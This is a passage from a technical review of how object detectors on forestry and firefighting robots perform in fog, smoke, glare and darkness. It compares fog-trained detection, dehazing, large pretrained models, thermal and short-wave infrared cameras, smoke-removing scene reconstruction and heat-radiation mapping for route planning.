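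An optical depth threshold is more useful than a label such as "dusty" because a robot can measure optical depth while it works. The threshold will differ between detectors and objects, so each machine needs its own.

Real fire smoke is harder to summarize in one number because it is uneven. In sample windows from the training recordings of Hsu and Jian, the areas where smoke blocked more than half of the light covered 23% of the picture but accounted for 68% of the total change in it. A detector's average score over a smoky picture can therefore look acceptable even if it misses everyone behind the smoke, because the people in the clear part raise the average, as the easy pictures did for the fire alarms. Smoke machines, which many experiments use instead of fire, fill almost the whole frame. In two collections of machine smoke, 96% and 100% of the picture area had lost at least a tenth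 of its light, compared with 51% in smoky cut-outs from the fire recordings.

Glare leaves a detector with even less information. Where the sun or a reflection has saturated neighbouring pixels, the difference between them is zero, so the first layer's filters return nothing, however strong the object's outline was. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) lists overexposure from direct sunlight and shiny surfaces as one of two main obstacles to the robot's cameras in the orchard; the other is the robot's own arms blocking the view. The navigation test described earlier measured how glare affected a robot, but the error was in a depth camera's distances, not in a detector's boxes.

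The drone study offers indirect evidence on veiling glare, which adds light to the picture much as fog does. When Levy Birkental and colleagues made the artificial airlight brighter without changing β, both models scored lower, and the clear-trained model's score fell further. Brighter airlight doesn't change the difference between the drone and the sky behind it, so weaker edges can't fully explain the drop. The detector probably also does worse on pictures paler than its training images, although the brighter airlight also strengthened the unnatural gradient between the centre and the corners. If overall brightness is part of the problem, training on paler pictures should help against veiling glare, but it can't recover the detail lost in saturated pixels.

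Lamps can also cause false detections. The high-scoring false alarms in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* included a warm wall lamp indoors and, for one of the two detectors, street lights at night. A drone searching for hotspots after dark would encounter similar lights on houses, vehicles and the fire crew's own machines.

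## What retraining, image cleaning and larger models recover

Engineers who want to keep using an ordinary camera in fog can train the detector on foggy pictures, clean each picture before detection, or use a larger model trained on more varied data. These remedies mostly reduce the domain shift and can't recover lost information. Training on foggy pictures has the strongest results so far, but nearly all of them come from artificial fog, with drones or road vehicles as the objects to detect.

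### Rendering fog onto clear pictures

Training requires thousands of foggy pictures with a box drawn around every object, and few such collections exist. Researchers therefore take clear pictures that already have boxes and add fog with the standard formula, I = J·t + A(1 − t). To calculate t, they need each pixel's distance from the camera, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain.

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, estimated depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts relative depth from a single picture. They rescaled its output so that d ran from 0 for the nearest parts of the scene to 1 for the farthest, and calculated t from d and β. They then smoothed the map of t so that its edges followed those in the picture, and took A from the brightest pixels. Since d is 1 at the farthest parts, β is their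 optical depth. At the five values of β they used, from 0.4 to 3.6, between 67% and 3% of the light from those parts gets through the fog.

This fog thickens with distance, unlike the fog in the ten-level drone test, but at the wrong rate. MiDaS predicts something close to the inverse of distance, and subtracting that from 1 doesn't give distance. If the nearest object is 5 m away and the farthest is the sky, a tree at 10 m gets a d of about 0.5. Half the fog in the picture then lies between 5 and 10 m, which is far too much for a real forest scene.

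*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) avoided the problem by using a driving simulator, which supplies the exact distance of every pixel. Its fog has optical ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The drawback is that the streets and cars are also computer-generated.

### What training on fog recovers

Pouladi and colleagues trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on 5,834 drone pictures. In separate runs, they replaced none, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the training pictures with foggy versions, each at one of five fog levels chosen at random. They tested every detector on the same set of clear pictures and on five foggy copies of that set.

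The detectors trained only on clear pictures had the lowest average mAP in fog, mainly because they missed drones. Their scores also varied most between fog levels. Pouladi and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the five mAP values divided by their mean. High variation matters for a robot because detection that works in light fog may fail as the fog thickens. Most of the improvement came from including any foggy pictures in training, and detectors trained on mixed and fully foggy sets differed comparatively little.

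The same pattern appeared in tests on four videos, where the detectors' boxes were linked from frame to frame. The tests measured multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the number of misses, false boxes and mix-ups between objects per true object. A system that detects nothing scores 0, and one with many false boxes can score below 0. With the tracking program ByteTrack, detectors trained on clear pictures averaged 0.69 in clear air and 0.10 in the thickest fog. Those trained on half foggy pictures averaged 0.81 and 0.49, and those trained only on foggy pictures averaged 0.77 and 0.51. Fog training did not lower the average score in clear air, although four videos are a small sample. Even after training only on foggy pictures, individual scores in the thickest fog ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

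Panwar and colleagues found a larger recovery in simulated traffic. In fog with an optical range of 50 m, a YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images detected 25% of the vehicles, compared with 62% in clear air. A detector trained on images with that fog detected 59%.

This result is close to a best case because Panwar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it on that same density, while a robot encounters fog of varying density. The simulated fog also lacks the noise of real airlight. Their dataset contains no pedestrians, so the result is weak evidence about recall for people.

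### How dehazing works and why it amplifies noise

Dehazing software runs the fog formula backwards. It estimates A and t from the picture and then calculates, for each pixel,

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t.

The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that researchers still use for comparison, estimates t from the darkest value in each small patch of an image. In clear outdoor pictures, almost every patch contains a pixel that is nearly black in red, green or blue, because of shadows or strong colours. Airlight raises this darkest value to about A(1 − t), so t is roughly 1 minus the darkest value divided by A. In the earlier example of fog with a 100 m range and A = 220, the darkest value in a patch 40 m away is about 154, which gives t = 0.3. With this t, the formula turns the trunk's recorded brightness of 166 back into 40.

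Small errors in t change the result substantially. An estimate of 0.25 would give the trunk a brightness of 4, and 0.35 would give it 66. The method also misidentifies pale surfaces as fog, because a patch of snow may contain no dark pixel.

Dividing by t also amplifies noise, raising its variance from σ² to σ²/t². *PhysDNet* (2026), which presents a dehazing network for vehicles, confirms this on 300 road images with known artificial noise.

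The division amplifies the object's contrast and the noise by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The cleaned picture therefore contains no more evidence of a person than the foggy one. It can still help a detector trained on clear pictures, because it restores edges to the strength the detector's filters were trained on.

Most newer dehazers are neural networks that learn from pairs of clear and artificially foggy pictures. Some estimate t and A, and others produce the clean picture directly.

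### Dehazing before detection

Panwar and colleagues compared dehazing with training on foggy images, using the same simulated pictures for both. The table gives mAP50 for vehicles. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air.

| Optical range of fog | Clear-trained | Clear-trained, with best dehazer | Fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
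| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

The best dehazer recovered 40 to 50% of the loss at each fog density. Training on foggy images recovered all of it in the two lighter fogs and 89% in the densest.

The dehazer that produced the most faithful pictures helped the detector less than an older method did. Researchers usually judge dehazing by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the cleaned picture with the true clear one. Each extra 10 decibels (dB) means a squared error ten times smaller. In the densest fog, DehazeFormer, a modern network adapted to the simulated pictures, reached 22.8 dB, while the older dark channel prior reached only 12.6 dB. Yet the detector found 44% of the vehicles after the dark channel prior and 41% after DehazeFormer. Panwar and colleagues explain that the older method exaggerates contrast, which makes the picture less faithful but gives the detector strong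 edges.

Some dehazers make detection worse. In a test reported in *PhysDNet*, adding artificial fog to real near-infrared road images cut a YOLOv8 detector's mAP from 14.3% to 8.6%. Two of the four existing dehazing networks in the comparison lowered it further, to 7.9% and 7.0%. The paper's own network, PhysDNet, which also uses LiDAR distances, raised it to 11.8%, recovering just over half the loss. For people, the score was 8.0% in clear air, 5.4% in fog and 6.7% after PhysDNet cleaned the images. All these scores are low, partly because the detector wasn't trained on this dataset, so small differences between the dehazers mean little.

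Dehazing helps less when the detector has been trained on fog. In the thickest fog of the drone videos, cleaning the images with DehazeFormer raised the average MOTA of detectors trained on clear images from 0.10 to 0.34, still below the 0.49 and 0.51 that fog-trained detectors reached without cleaning. Cleaning slightly lowered the fog-trained detectors' averages, to 0.44 and 0.50. In one video, a detector trained on clear images found nothing in the fog, but after cleaning it drew so many false boxes that its score fell to −0.58.

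A detector can also be trained on cleaned images. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of work on aerial and satellite images, compared several dehazers this way and found that the choice of dehazer made much less difference once the detector had trained on dehazed images. This fits the drone results, in which training on similar images mattered more than how clean the images looked.

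### When the air is clear

A robot that always runs its dehazer will also process clear pictures. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, measured the effect on street scenes. They tested AOD-Net, a small dehazing network, and their own version, AOD-NetX, which concentrates on regions where a quick first detector finds possible objects. A larger YOLO detector then ran on the cleaned picture.

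| Pipeline | mAP, clear | mAP, foggy |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| AOD-NetX, then YOLOv5x | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv8x | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| AOD-NetX, then YOLOv8x | 0.515 | 0.611 |

AOD-NetX gave the best scores in fog but lowered scores on clear pictures, by 0.075 with YOLOv5x and 0.009 with YOLOv8x. Kumar and Chadha suggest that it distorts clear pictures because it learned mainly from foggy ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain AOD-Net improved detection in clear air after they trained it on the same foggy collection. AOD-NetX's regional processing may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the other changes.

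One proposal is to switch the dehazer on only when haze passes a threshold. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes a related system, in which a small network classifies the fog as light, medium or heavy and selects a matching dehazer. The system raised mAP by up to 13 points on real foggy images. For a robot, such a switch adds another component that can fail, and a single choice may not suit a frame in which patchy smoke leaves some areas clear and others heavily obscured.

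### Larger pretrained models

Large models learn from more varied pictures than a standard detector does, and many are transformers, which can make more use of an object's surroundings. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) used real road pictures to compare YOLOv8 with Co-DETR, a large transformer, and SAM3, a general-purpose model that finds whatever a text prompt names. The mean mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 34% for YOLOv8, 53% for Co-DETR and 56% for SAM3.

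The test covered 25 combinations of route and conditions, with 30 pictures each. The first three rows below are averages over four routes.

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33% | 58% | 61% |
| Direct sunlight | 35% | 60% | 59% |
| No light | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| No light, highway only | 13% | 26% | 27% |

On unlit highways, even SAM3 dropped to less than half its usual score. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to the combination of darkness and motion blur at high speed. Images from a slow forestry machine would have less blur. On unlit rural roads, SAM3 still reached 54%, while Co-DETR fell to 29% and YOLOv8 to 28%.

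Comparisons between the models are more reliable than comparisons between weather conditions. On the campus route, the only one with well-lit reference pictures, both large models scored about 69% in fog but 60% and 50% in good light. The foggy pictures probably showed easier scenes, since fog doesn't make cars easier to see. The gap between the models may also be somewhat too large, because Gohari and colleagues discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5. This penalizes a detector whose confidence drops in bad weather, even if its boxes are correct.

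Large models are too slow for many robots, but they can label training pictures for a small model. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3, rather than human annotators, to draw boxes around the objects in the unlabelled part of their collection, about 155,000 pictures, and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's mean mAP rose from 34% to 50%, which closes almost three-quarters of the gap to SAM3, and its mAP on foggy highways rose from 17% to 45%. The retrained model runs as fast as before.

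Some of this gain probably comes from testing the detector on streets it had already seen in training. The test pictures came from the same recordings as the training pictures, which were only half a second apart, so the detector may have trained on nearly identical views. It also gained most on residential streets in direct sunlight, where fog played no part. In smoke, there is a further risk that if the large model misses a person behind a plume, the small model will learn from its labels that the area is empty.

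### From fog to smoke

None of the fog-trained detectors above was tested in real smoke. Training on faint edges and pale backgrounds should help in thin, even smoke, but even real haze can differ greatly from artificial haze. In the *PhysDNet* comparison, a dehazing network called DEA-Net reached 33.7 dB on artificial fog but 19.9 dB on real outdoor haze, which means its squared error was about 24 times as large on the real haze. Some of that drop comes from the change from near-infrared to colour images.

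Smoke is also patchier than rendered fog. It may hide one person but not another at the same distance, or hide a person's upper body while the legs stay sharp. A detector trained on uniform fog has never learned from such images.

Hsu and Jian tested how much the layout of smoke matters when training networks to remove it. Networks trained on public haze or smoke collections failed on their recordings of real fires. Computer-generated smoke with the right mix of thick and thin areas was worse training data than smoke transferred from real recordings, because it broke into many small fragments. Training on the transferred smoke alone raised PSNR in dense smoke by 1.98 dB over the untreated picture, which cuts the squared error by about 37%, and left clear areas almost unchanged. This is a modest gain in similarity to the smoke-free picture, and such similarity was a poor guide to detection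 in the simulated traffic.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Color-Dense Illumination Adjustment Network for Removing Haze and Smoke*, pointed out that burning solids usually give white smoke and burning liquids black smoke, while dehazers assume white haze. Flames also cause errors in software that estimates the atmospheric light, A, from the brightest pixels. They multiplied the airlight term by a smoke colour, which raised PSNR from 25.3 to 31.2 dB on artificial smoke. That smoke came in shades of grey, so the test hardly covered the brown and yellow tints of forest fire smoke. They showed the benefit for detection only in sample pictures.

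In *RB-Dust*, an early study of detection in real farm dust, Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023) photographed a person standing beside a tractor's track and cleaned the pictures with a dehazing method. After cleaning, an ordinary detector's mAP in heavy dust rose from 0.08 to 0.28 at 20 m but barely changed at 10 m. Each figure is based on five pictures, so a single extra detection could explain the gain. The dehazing methods they tried removed thin dust well but had no visible effect on dense dust.

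Smoke also moves, which could help a robot. A person hidden by a plume in one frame may have been visible a second earlier, but a detector that processes each frame separately can't use the earlier view. Training on single images with rendered fog doesn't teach it to use earlier frames.

Better training data would have to pair images of real smoke with clear views of the same scenes. In *SmokeBench*, Jin, Chen and Yang (2025) identify the lack of such pairs as the main obstacle to smoke removal and provide their own collection. Their images show early-stage fires as surveillance cameras would record them, a very different view from that of a machine moving between trees.

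## Thermal cameras and the models that read their images

Retraining and dehazing can only use the light that reaches a colour camera. A thermal camera instead records the heat that surfaces give off, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 µm, so it can show a person in darkness or behind cool smoke. It can fail to do so when there is dense fog, hot smoke or flames, or when the surroundings are as warm as the person. Detectors trained on colour images also tend to do worse on thermal ones.

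### Emitted and reflected heat

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a warmer surface emits more. At everyday temperatures the emission peaks near 10 µm, so a camera for this band needs neither daylight nor a lamp. Surfaces also reflect radiation from their surroundings. For an object at temperature T, seen through air, smoke or fog at temperature T_m, the camera receives roughly

L = t·[ε·B(T) + (1 − ε)·L_s] + (1 − t)·B(T_m).

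B(T) is the radiation that a perfect emitter at temperature T gives off in the camera's band. The emissivity ε is the fraction of this that the real surface emits, L_s is the radiation arriving from the surroundings, and t is the fraction that gets through the medium at thermal wavelengths. Skin, bark, soil and leaves have emissivities above about 0.9, so their brightness depends mostly on their temperature. Polished metal has a low emissivity, so a shiny machine panel may mostly reflect the cold sky or a warm engine nearby.

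The last term corresponds to airlight in the formula for colour cameras, except that the medium emits this radiation itself. As before, t reduces the measured difference between a person and the ground beside them.

A thermal camera's noise limits how small a temperature difference it can register. Manufacturers state this noise as the noise-equivalent temperature difference, which is 0.02 to 0.1 °C for typical uncooled cameras according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026). The same paper reports that the background around people in a collection of thermal road images varied by a median of 0.39 °C, several times the camera noise. So in clear air, uneven surroundings probably hide a faint person before camera noise does.

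A thermal camera's range in fog depends heavily on the temperature difference between the target and its background. *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?*, a page by the camera maker FLIR, assumes a difference of 10 °C and a detection threshold of 0.15 °C. The camera can then detect the target until fog reduces the difference to 1.5% of its original value, which corresponds to an optical depth of 4.2 in the thermal band. If the target is only 1 °C warmer than its background, the limit is an optical depth of 1.9, so the camera sees less than half as far through the same fog.

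### When a person is as warm as the background

Thermal crossover happens when an object and its background reach the same temperature and the contrast between them disappears. A person whose clothing is at 30 °C looks dark against sunlit ground at 40 °C. As the ground cools in the evening, it passes through 30 °C, and by night the person looks bright. Around the crossover, the person's outline can vanish even in clear air, although the face or hands may still stand out.

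*Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) measured the optical range below which the contrast of heated panels collapsed in fog. Staff of the camera maker ADASKY co-wrote the study, which tested ADASKY's own cameras. The team placed four panels, at 30, 40, 50 and 60 °C, in a 30 m fog hall whose two halves averaged 30 and 37 °C. With a 30-degree lens, that optical range was 15 m for the three hotter panels and 22 m for the coolest. With a 60-degree lens, it was 20 to 29 m for the hotter panels and 49 m for the coolest, which the team attributes to the coolest panel being close to the hall's temperature.

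A forestry machine is likely to meet the same problem on a warm day. *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures* (Baydemir, 2026) lists thermal crossover among the physical causes of failure in wildfire systems, along with hot surfaces that the software mistakes for fire. Sunlit rock and a harvester's exhaust are likely examples of such surfaces.

### Hot smoke and flames

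Smoke particles are too small to block much thermal radiation. Jain and colleagues add that smoke cools quickly as it moves away from the fire, so it usually stops glowing too. Baydemir's review also finds that thermal cameras generally see through smoke better than visible-light cameras, but warns that laboratory tests and controlled burns have limited realism.

Hot smoke can interfere with a thermal image even when it absorbs very little radiation, because anything that absorbs radiation also emits it. At a wavelength of 10 µm, a perfect emitter at 300 °C gives off about 10.6 times as much radiation as one at 27 °C. A layer of smoke at 300 °C that absorbs only a tenth of the radiation passing through it therefore emits slightly more than an object at 27 °C. If a person is 10 °C warmer than that object, the extra radiation reaching the camera is only about a seventh of what the smoke adds.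 The person is hard to pick out if the smoke's emission varies by that much from place to place, as it easily could in a turbulent plume.

Flames are worse for thermal cameras. *Research on Through-Flame Imaging Using Mid-Wave Infrared Camera Based on Flame Filter* tested whether a camera could see heated targets through the flame of an alcohol lamp. Targets at 20 and 40 °C stayed hidden, and an outline appeared at 80 °C. Human skin is roughly 34 °C, which falls between the two hidden targets. The camera worked at shorter wavelengths than the thermal cameras on most robots, so these temperatures may not apply to them. The flame was also tiny, and a larger fire might hide even hotter targets.

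Very hot objects can also exceed the camera's measuring range. *Perception Testing in Fog for Autonomous Flight* (Gorospe and Deneke, 2022) describes a thermal camera, chosen for a joint NASA and Sandia test, that covers scenes up to 140 °C in its sensitive mode and up to 500 °C in its less sensitive one. A robot at the fire line must either carry two cameras or give up one of two things, measuring the fire or keeping faint detail elsewhere.

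### How far thermal cameras see through fog

Published calculations disagree sharply about how much fog affects thermal radiation. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculates that even very dense fog has no significant effect. The fog in its example halves visible light in about a metre, which limits optical range to 4 m.

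FLIR's page reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for dense fog, using ranges calculated from models of the atmosphere and the camera rather than measured. In fog with a visual range of 610 m, a long-wave thermal camera sees about four times as far as the naked eye. When the visual range is below about 300 m, the camera has almost no advantage.

Droplet size probably accounts for much of this disagreement. In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions*, Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson (2019) tested cameras outdoors in natural haze, fog, rain and snow, using contrast boards at 0.5, 1 and 2 km, which they heated for part of the campaign. They report that longer wavelengths get through haze and small-droplet fog better, but that wavelength makes little difference in dense fog with large droplets. In *Automotive sensing*, Judd, Thornton and Richards (2019) report fog-chamber data, which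 they describe as qualitative, showing that light to moderate fog affected thermal cameras significantly less than visible and short-wave infrared cameras or a low-resolution LiDAR. FLIR's page thanks Richards for advice, so the study may not be independent of the camera maker.

The most useful detection rates come from the ADASKY test, in which Rivera Velázquez and colleagues ran YOLOv5s, a small detector trained only on colour pictures, on thermal video of a person and a parked electric car. The cameras had 640 × 480 pixels and different lenses. The table gives the detection rates at 25 m and the person's height in the picture, calculated for someone 1.7 m tall.

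| Lens angle | Person's height | Person, 11 m fog | Person, 13 m fog | Person, 15 m fog | Person, 16–20 m fog | Car, 15 m fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 137 pixels | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 81 pixels | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 60° | 38 pixels | 2% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| 90° | 22 pixels | 0% | 0% | 11% | 46% | 0% |

The fog figures are optical ranges. At an optical range of 13 m, only 0.3% of visible light survives a 25 m path. If the fog had weakened thermal radiation equally, a person 10 °C warmer than the background would have appeared only 0.03 °C warmer, which is less than the camera's stated noise of up to 0.05 °C. Thermal radiation must therefore have passed through this fog more easily than visible light, contrary to what FLIR's models suggest for dense fog. This advantage abruptly disappeared at an optical range of 10 m, where no lens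 produced any detections at 25 m and all four heated panels faded to about the brightness of the fog. This also contradicts the 2018 calculation.

With the widest lens, the detection rate at 25 m was still only 46% after the fog had thinned to a visibility of between 51 and 160 m. In those conditions, the person's small size in the image was a bigger problem than the fog. A narrow lens fixes this but covers less of the scene. At 10 m, the 18-degree camera covers a strip only 3.2 m wide, and a machine would need 20 of them to cover the full circle.

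These rates probably overstate the detector's reliability. The team counted any box on the person or car as a detection, whatever its class or confidence, and ignored boxes elsewhere, so the test did not measure false alarms. A person standing in a bare hall is also easier to find than one among trunks and branches. But the warm hall reduced the contrast, and the detector had never been trained on thermal images, which may have lowered the rates.

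Fog both fades and blurs thermal pictures. Redman, van der Laan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring resolution degradation of long-wavelength infrared imagery in fog*, photographed the sharp edge of a heated target and found that thicker fog weakened fine detail more than coarse detail. Small, distant people should therefore disappear first. Moisture on the camera can obscure people at any distance, because thermal radiation hardly passes through liquid water. According to the 2018 drone study, condensation on the lens significantly degrades the picture. ADASKY's camera has a lens heater that draws 3.5 watts.

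### Short-wave infrared cameras

Short-wave infrared cameras work at wavelengths of about 1 to 2.5 µm. When objects are at everyday temperatures, these cameras record reflected light, much as colour cameras do, so a person doesn't glow in the picture and an unlit forest looks dark. The transmission measurements in the first section showed that fog weakens light at 1.55 µm about as much as visible light, so there is little reason to expect a large gain in fog from these cameras.

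*Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2025) compared two short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras with a visible-light camera in the same French fog facility as the ADASKY test. A person and a car stayed in place while the fog thickened and cleared. The models had been trained only on colour images. The table gives recall over all 87 foggy images, before and after the team clipped extreme pixel values and stretched the contrast.

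| Camera | YOLOv8 | YOLOv8, stretched | Grounded SAM | Grounded SAM, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 59% | – | 57% | – |
| Short-wave, Xenics | 45% | 63% | 43% | 58% |
| Short-wave, SVS | 57% | 58% | 67% | 69% |

Stretching the contrast raised recall by 18 and 15 percentage points for the Xenics camera but by no more than 2 for the SVS. Mehra and colleagues didn't stretch the visible images, so the Xenics camera's small lead may come from the processing. Even without stretching, the SVS had 10 points higher recall than the visible camera with Grounded SAM, but its precision was 54%, against 96% for the visible camera. Mehra and colleagues also found that the short-wave cameras stayed usable for longer as the fog thickened. This evidence is encouraging but weak because it comes from a single scene.

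Short-wave cameras did better in an industry test described in Laser Focus World's *SWIR cameras spot unwanted activities through fog and at night*. The company sInfraRed and a customer ran the test to establish the value of short-wave cameras for reconnaissance. They ranked a short-wave camera against a thermal camera and two other types in four kinds of weather, and the short-wave camera came first six times and second six times. The rankings don't show how far any of the cameras could see. A thermal camera is still the more natural choice for a robot that has to find people at night.

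### What a network loses in a thermal picture

A thermal camera records one value per pixel, compared with three for a colour camera. In thermal images, bark, clothing and printed signs lose most of their pattern if their surfaces are at an even temperature. Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels; on the NASA and Sandia test rig, the colour camera had 15 times as many. Jain and colleagues found that SIFT, a long-established method for matching points between pictures, failed on their thermal images because these had too little texture and contrast.

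A less obvious problem is that contrast scaling can change how an object looks from one frame to the next. A thermal camera typically measures 16,384 levels (14 bits), but most object detectors and all ordinary screens use 256 (8 bits), so software has to compress the range. Suppose it spreads the 256 levels evenly between the coldest and hottest points in view. If the scene runs from 10 to 35 °C, a person 5 °C warmer than the ground is 51 levels brighter. When a hot engine at 140 °C enters the picture, the same person is only 10 levels brighter, although neither the person nor the ground has changed temperature. Real cameras use more elaborate methods, but the effect remains.

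With the narrowest lens in the ADASKY test, the contrast of the 30 °C panel was 173% higher in the thinnest fog than in clear air. Uniform fog can only reduce the true difference between a panel and its surroundings, so the increase probably came from the scaling or from a change in the room's temperature. Rivera Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses information and that another method could give different results. ADASKY had tuned its method for human viewers. Training and running a detector on the full 14-bit data would avoid much of the problem.

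The camera's housing also adds to the signal as it warms. Many cameras correct for this by closing a shutter and taking an image of its even surface. According to Rivera Velázquez and colleagues, this interrupts the picture for about half a second every two or three minutes, and the picture gets worse between corrections. A machine moving at 1.5 m per second would travel less than a metre during the interruption. ADASKY sells a camera without a shutter, so these claims also help to sell its product.

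Season and air temperature change how people appear in thermal images. In winter, a person in thick clothing may appear as a bright face above a dim body, while on hot summer ground the whole figure may be darker than its surroundings. Mehra and colleagues list this variation as a drawback of thermal cameras. Humid summer air also absorbs more thermal radiation than dry winter air, according to FLIR. A detector trained in one season therefore needs testing in another before anyone relies on it.

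### From colour to thermal, and from one camera to another

YOLOv5s detected a person in thermal images without any thermal training, so some of what a network learns from colour images carries over. A warm, upright figure keeps its outline in a thermal image, but the car was much harder to detect, perhaps because a parked electric car is close to air temperature and shows few of the edges visible in a colour image.

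Training on thermal pictures makes models considerably better at reading them. *Thermal-Det* (2026) compared versions of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. The version with extra training on labelled thermal pictures scored significantly higher on every dataset than the one trained only on colour pictures. *AnyThermal* (2026) found that the layers of a network that turn pixels into features miss cues specific to thermal pictures when they are trained only on colour.

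Labelled thermal pictures are scarce, so both projects transfer knowledge from colour pictures. In this method, called distillation, a colour camera and a thermal camera photograph the same scene. A network already trained on colour pictures processes the colour one, and a second network learns to produce matching features from the thermal one, so nobody has to label the thermal pictures by hand. *AnyThermal* combined paired pictures from several environments and achieved the best results to date in outlining objects and recognizing places. The method needs a usable colour picture, so the pairs have to be taken in clear air, and the training would not include smoke that glows in the thermal band.

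Even two thermal cameras can differ enough to cause domain shift. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained YOLOv8 detectors on several thermal drone datasets and tested each detector on the other datasets. The scores below are mAP with a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

| Training pictures | Tested on FLIR camera | Tested on InfraTec camera |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR camera | 0.625 | 0.459 |
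| InfraTec camera | 0.614 | 0.690 |

A detector trained on InfraTec pictures lost almost nothing on FLIR pictures, but one trained on FLIR pictures scored a third lower on InfraTec pictures than the detector trained for that camera. Detectors trained on two other collections scored 0.751 and 0.764 on the FLIR pictures, well above the detector trained on FLIR pictures, so matching the camera isn't always best. Varied or cleaner training data may matter more, since the researchers found recording and labelling faults in some of the collections.

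The shift between training and deployment is even larger for forest robots, because much of the available thermal training data comes from roads. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) used a FLIR collection of street scenes to train a detector meant to find people under trees.

### Rebuilding the scene behind smoke

Smoke hides parts of a scene in a colour image. A thermal image shows those parts, but in less detail. SmokeSeer, a method by Jain and colleagues, combines colour and thermal images from many viewpoints into a three-dimensional model of the scene, then leaves out the smoke.

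The input is video from a drone with a colour and a thermal camera mounted close together. The software first works out where each picture was taken. To do this, it marks the smoke in the colour pictures and ignores those areas, reconstructs the camera positions separately for colour and thermal, and then matches points between the two kinds of picture to align them.

Next it builds a rough model from the thermal images alone. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until views of the model match the images. Last, it adds a second set of blobs for the smoke. These can move and are far more opaque in colour than in thermal views, whereas the surface blobs stay still and are equally opaque in both. The software adjusts both sets together, and drawing only the surface blobs gives a view without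 smoke.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten computer-generated scenes of 150 frames each. The full method reached a PSNR of 19.9 dB, compared with 15.1 dB when it used only colour images and 14.4 dB for a dehazing network followed by Gaussian splatting. Adding thermal images thus cut the squared error by about two-thirds. A rule that all smoke should be similarly opaque added 1.0 dB. The rule that smoke is grey added only 0.1 dB, so brown forest smoke may not affect the method much.

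The method has no scores for real smoke. The team flew a fire department's drone over real scenes, made a separate flight without smoke for reference, and compared the pictures by eye. The reconstructions are clearer than the smoky originals but contain leftover wisps and washed-out colours. The method fails when smoke is dense enough to hide the scene completely.

The whole method depends on the assumption that smoke is transparent to the thermal camera except very near the fire. The simulated scenes can't test this assumption because their thermal pictures are also simulated. The last stage allows for some smoke in the thermal view, but the second stage treats the thermal pictures as nearly free of it. A glowing plume beside the flames could therefore appear in the model as a solid surface.

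The method is also unsuited to steering a robot. One real scene takes about an hour and 40 minutes on a powerful workstation, and because the surface blobs can't move, the model can't properly represent a person walking behind the smoke. The method could help a fire crew study a building or a slope after a flight, but Jain and colleagues did not measure whether it helps a detector find people.

### Mapping a fire's heat

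Thermal cameras can also show a robot where it would be too hot to go, but only indirectly, because they measure the temperature of surfaces, while the danger comes from radiation crossing the space between them. In *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots*, Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) calculated this radiation for Spot, a four-legged robot, as it walked past a propane fire.

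The robot's stereo cameras give a distance for each point, and the thermal camera adds a temperature. The software groups points hotter than 100 °C, takes the largest group as the fire and fits a hemisphere of surface area A over it. It then estimates the fire's power with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature:

P = σ·A·T⁴·γ, and q(r) = χ·P / (4πr²).

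Here σ is a physical constant, γ = 0.4 is a correction the team chose by experiment, and χ = 0.35 is the share of the fire's power that leaves as radiation. q(r) is the radiation per square metre at distance r. The robot avoids places where q exceeds 2.5 kilowatts (kW) per square metre and prefers cooler routes elsewhere. In the experiments, it walked straight over the burner when the gas was off and took a detour when the burner was lit. When a wall stood in front of the fire, the robot used the sheltered strip beside the wall.

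Wagner and colleagues checked the estimate by heating half a litre of water 45 cm from the fire. They measured 6.4 kW per square metre, but the robot's model predicted 10.8. The model therefore set the safe distance at 0.93 m instead of 0.71 m, which is farther from the fire than necessary.

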